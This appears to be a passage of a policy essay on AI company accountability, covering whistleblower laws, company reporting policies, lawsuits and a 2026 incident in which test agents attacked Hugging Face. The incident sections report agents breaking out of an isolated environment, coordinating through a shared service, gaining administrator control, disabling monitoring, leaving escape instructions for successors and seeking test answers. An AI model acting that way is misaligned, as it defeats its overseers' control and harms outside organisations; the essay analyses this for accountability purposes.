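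OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but saying so didn't require it to do anything. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and thezvi reasonably treats those rules as an early test. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Silence from OpenAI's employees is therefore less reassuring than it was before October.

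### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection in the United States. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending.

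| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a link through work | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI safety duties | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law |
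| Who may receive them | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Includes Congress, the Justice Department and the employer |
| Main gaps | Most other staff, contractors, and disclosures to the press | Dangers that break no rule | No financial reward, and no general right to go to the press |

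Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's lower threshold. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a federal agency, they could have argued that escaping agents were a substantial and specific danger to the public, but would have struggled to show that 50 people might die. SB 53 would still have protected the employee for reporting a violation of the company's duties under that law.

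Both laws would probably give the three dismissed researchers little protection for their contacts with METR and Redwood Research, because these are private organisations and the laws mainly protect disclosures to government or inside the company. The laws are more likely to protect objections the researchers made to their own managers, if those objections concerned a sufficiently serious danger.

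EU law goes further by protecting some people who speak publicly, for example when authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has run an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. An engineer employed in California could use the channel, but a European court would probably be little help if their American employer retaliated.

The federal bill would offer stronger remedies. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. Workers would have six years to file a claim, and companies couldn't use clauses signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley names restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as the problem in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which reports that 22 groups support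 his bill.

Support has not yet been enough to pass the bill. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If that route fails, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when a new Congress begins. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses and have promised more oversight of AI companies.

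The Great American AI Act, a rival bipartisan draft released in June, contains its own whistleblower protections but would override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The final wording would determine whether the protections in California's SB 53 survived.

### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the exit agreements became public. In it, the company offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and tells staff that they may report to government agencies. Under the Preparedness Framework, employees can also use the policy to report violations of the framework.

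In the same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to promise that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy and that the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. A few months earlier, one of its founders had acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that the people who signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

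Anthropic's promise covers public criticism, which OpenAI's reporting channels do not. Confidentiality rules still limit the promise's value, because a former employee may be free to call the company reckless but not to publish the test result that would prove it.

Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct, which ban retaliation but cover AI safety as one subject among many. In its 2025 safety framework, xAI says only that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to directors every quarter. These requirements reduce the difference between the companies' written policies.

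OpenAI's ban on retaliation doesn't settle who decides whether the company has retaliated. The ban was more than a year old when OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The company itself investigated them, judged the evidence and announced that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. An employee who reads the policy today has no independent ruling on that case to rely on.

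## What courts, investigators and disclosure laws add

OpenAI investigated the three researchers it fired and published little more than its conclusion. State officials and opposing lawyers can sometimes make a company hand over its evidence. Internal records help outsiders check a company's public statements because they can show what people there knew when it made them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has produced an unusually full record of this kind, although OpenAI wrote much of it.

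### What OpenAI said in July and in August

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI published a much longer technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day, written by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor. The numbers of agents and messages below are METR's, as reported in Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

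| Subject | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Findings published on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tests run in "a highly isolated environment" | Agents had used a software flaw to reach the internet by 26 May |
| Earlier signs | None mentioned | Staff saw forbidden internet access in late May and investigated an alert on 27 June |
| Coordination | None mentioned | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files; about 700 joined the attack |
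| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | OpenAI detected it on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement |

The May breakouts happened during training, but the June alert concerned the same hacking test that later led to the attack. OpenAI reports that staff traced the alert to agents using a shared software service to leave each other messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the service crashed, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

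It is harder to say whether the July statement was dishonest. OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated, and it says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. The people who approved the statement may not have known about May. But responders had found the compromised service on 5 July, so the company had reason to describe the isolation more cautiously. A reader in July would have greatly overestimated how well the isolation worked. Even honest executives can give false assurances about safeguards if they don't have accurate information.

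OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying itself within a day of connecting its models to the attack. But Hugging Face was already reconstructing what had happened and might have discovered OpenAI's involvement anyway.

OpenAI published its fuller account after five weeks of pressure. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions about the attack from journalists at a round table. On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about "multiple red flags", quoting accounts of an agent that had left escape instructions for its successors and of disconnected monitoring systems. OpenAI's August report therefore covered something that others were already about to reveal. It still contained details that hurt the company, above all the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

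OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It confined the report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained of a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May and June, so outsiders had only OpenAI's account of why it missed them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings.

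### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power than METR to demand records. He served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. No court has tested these allegations yet.

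According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also lists attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. In late July, OpenAI had told the public about "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed passwords or similar credentials on other services. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since some of the 80 may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI, but the July update gave readers little reason to expect so many.

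The two sides also disagree about who alerted whom. The state writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI writes in its August report that it detected suspicious activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face. Emails and security logs should settle this if the case reaches that stage.

Investigators don't always get what they want from a subpoena. California says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

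### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. Press coverage followed the next day, so the company seems to have spoken before journalists found out. But people were already asking whether similar breaches had happened elsewhere, and a later leak would have been especially embarrassing. The disclosure is good evidence of openness under those conditions and weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under less scrutiny.

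KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed such failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed none, which could mean that they had no such failures, didn't notice them, or chose not to disclose them.

The law did not require any of them to speak. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell a state office about a "critical safety incident". KQED explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even a report to the state would not necessarily have reached the public.

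In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring companies to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request closely matches OpenAI's own accident, so it is more informative than general support for regulation. But the changes Engadget quotes concern monitoring and security, and a company could comply with them without telling the public about an escape.

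### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had illegally turned a charity into a business. The trial in spring 2026 made public Brockman's personal work journals, along with text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed their common rival, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

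Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman could not be trusted. They questioned him about a statement by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who described him as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that Altman repeatedly answered that he had not seen such testimony. Murati worked closely with Altman, so her opinion deserves weight, but it is a judgment of his character and doesn't identify a false public statement about safety.

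OpenAI's lawyers produced evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that it would probably need large investors and a for-profit arm. This weakened his claim that he was deceived. It also shows that OpenAI's founders were privately discussing a for-profit arm about a year before they created one, so a donor or recruit who thought the non-profit structure was settled in 2018 knew less than the founders did.

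On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He had three years to claim that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and two to claim that they had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed those claims. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust question remained open.

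OpenAI's victory is therefore no evidence that it kept its promises. The exhibits are also a poor sample of its conduct, because lawyers choose documents to win. Musk, who owns a competitor, had reason to look for the most damaging lines in years of messages, and OpenAI had reason to look for those that made Musk seem inconsistent. Court documents are most useful for establishing narrow facts, such as whether someone knew about a plan by a certain date, and much less useful for judging how often a company misleads people. The same caution applies to the passages California quotes in its complaint.

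### When the law makes a statement enforceable

Until recently, a company that violated its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. For example, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI released a coding model in 2025 that violated the safety policy it had published that August. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and has prohibited misleading statements about whether they do.

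Legal scrutiny should make companies' descriptions of current practice more reliable, but it should do less for their promises. A company can still rewrite a promise before breaking it, but it can't change whether it was monitoring its models on the day it said it was.

The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model without a promised safeguard, and that the state has a 30% chance of catching it. The expected fine is $300,000, so the fine alone wouldn't stop the company. If a court could also make it surrender the profit, the expected loss would rise to $15.3 million, still far less than the gain. A court order that delayed the company's next model might cost it much more. California is suing for OpenAI's profits from the allegedly risky practices and for an order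 to change them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 also omits the outside audits that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had included in his earlier bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's prediction that audits could return under California's next governor. Illinois has passed an audit law, and New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the largest developers, takes effect in January 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act or giving the Commission misleading information. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims by companies in most industries, so it doesn't need an AI law to act against a false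 assurance of safety.

### How people argue about a breach

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made an early public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity but was treating it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

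The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered a further duty under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project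 added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

The dispute is about what the framework means and what the model can do. OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework alongside the release, so nobody could have relied on that interpretation beforehand. OpenAI was cautious about hacking, applying the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out dangerous ability. It was not cautious about long-range autonomy, for which it concedes it has no definitive test. It relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour weren't necessary. Both choices may be reasonable.

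SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to reject OpenAI's reading, which would have been final under a purely voluntary policy. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had not rated the risks of its new models as it had said it would. In May OpenAI wrote, in the Frontier Governance Framework that SB 53 requires, that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas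 Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards. But OpenAI may have assigned them and kept them private, in which case whether it kept its promise would depend on exactly what it had promised to publish. An investigator could find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers by asking for the assessments.

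### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes SB 53 as a very low floor, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company that wants to avoid penalties could therefore promise very little, or write so vaguely that nobody could prove a violation. There was some sign of this with climate targets, which disappeared more often where environmental disclosure was mandatory.

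The evidence from AI companies is mixed. OpenAI keeps the document the law requires separate from the one it uses to test models. That would make it easy to put only weak promises in the legal document, but it covers loss of control and the testing document doesn't. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI promised more in the legal document than it was ready to do.

Most of the important loosening also came too early for SB 53 to have caused it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all added conditions about competitors by April 2025, five months before California enacted the law. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, so legal risk may have contributed, but competition already gave the company a reason to loosen its commitments.

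Vague wording also protects a company only partly. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own text, so a text with few definite duties is hard to violate. But deception law generally depends on what a reasonable person would take a statement to mean. California is using this kind of law against OpenAI, and the state can rely on broad assurances about monitoring and secure testing even though they contain no threshold or deadline.

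I think liability is a bigger threat to candour. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Outsiders need this information to interpret OpenAI's claim in November that it monitors all internal deployments with tools, since agents may be able to switch a monitor off. A cautious lawyer who sees the state use such admissions might advise the company to publish fewer of them. A legal duty to report serious escapes would reduce the temptation to withhold information, because the company could then also be penalised for not reporting.

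### Enforcement so far

Critics have based arguments on SB 53, but California does not appear to have announced any penalty under it. The state's suit over the Hugging Face attack instead cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate AI regulation.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, among others. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and the total could be large if a court counted each affected user separately. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the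 product and will keep improving it.

The ChatGPT cases concern a product that millions of people use, and the injuries at issue give a court something definite to examine. California's case is closer to the promises in safety frameworks, because it concerns whether OpenAI misled the public about how it controls unreleased models. A judgment would give other companies a standard for their own assurances. A settlement might bring better safeguards sooner, but it could leave undecided whether OpenAI's statements were true, as the verdict in Musk's case did.
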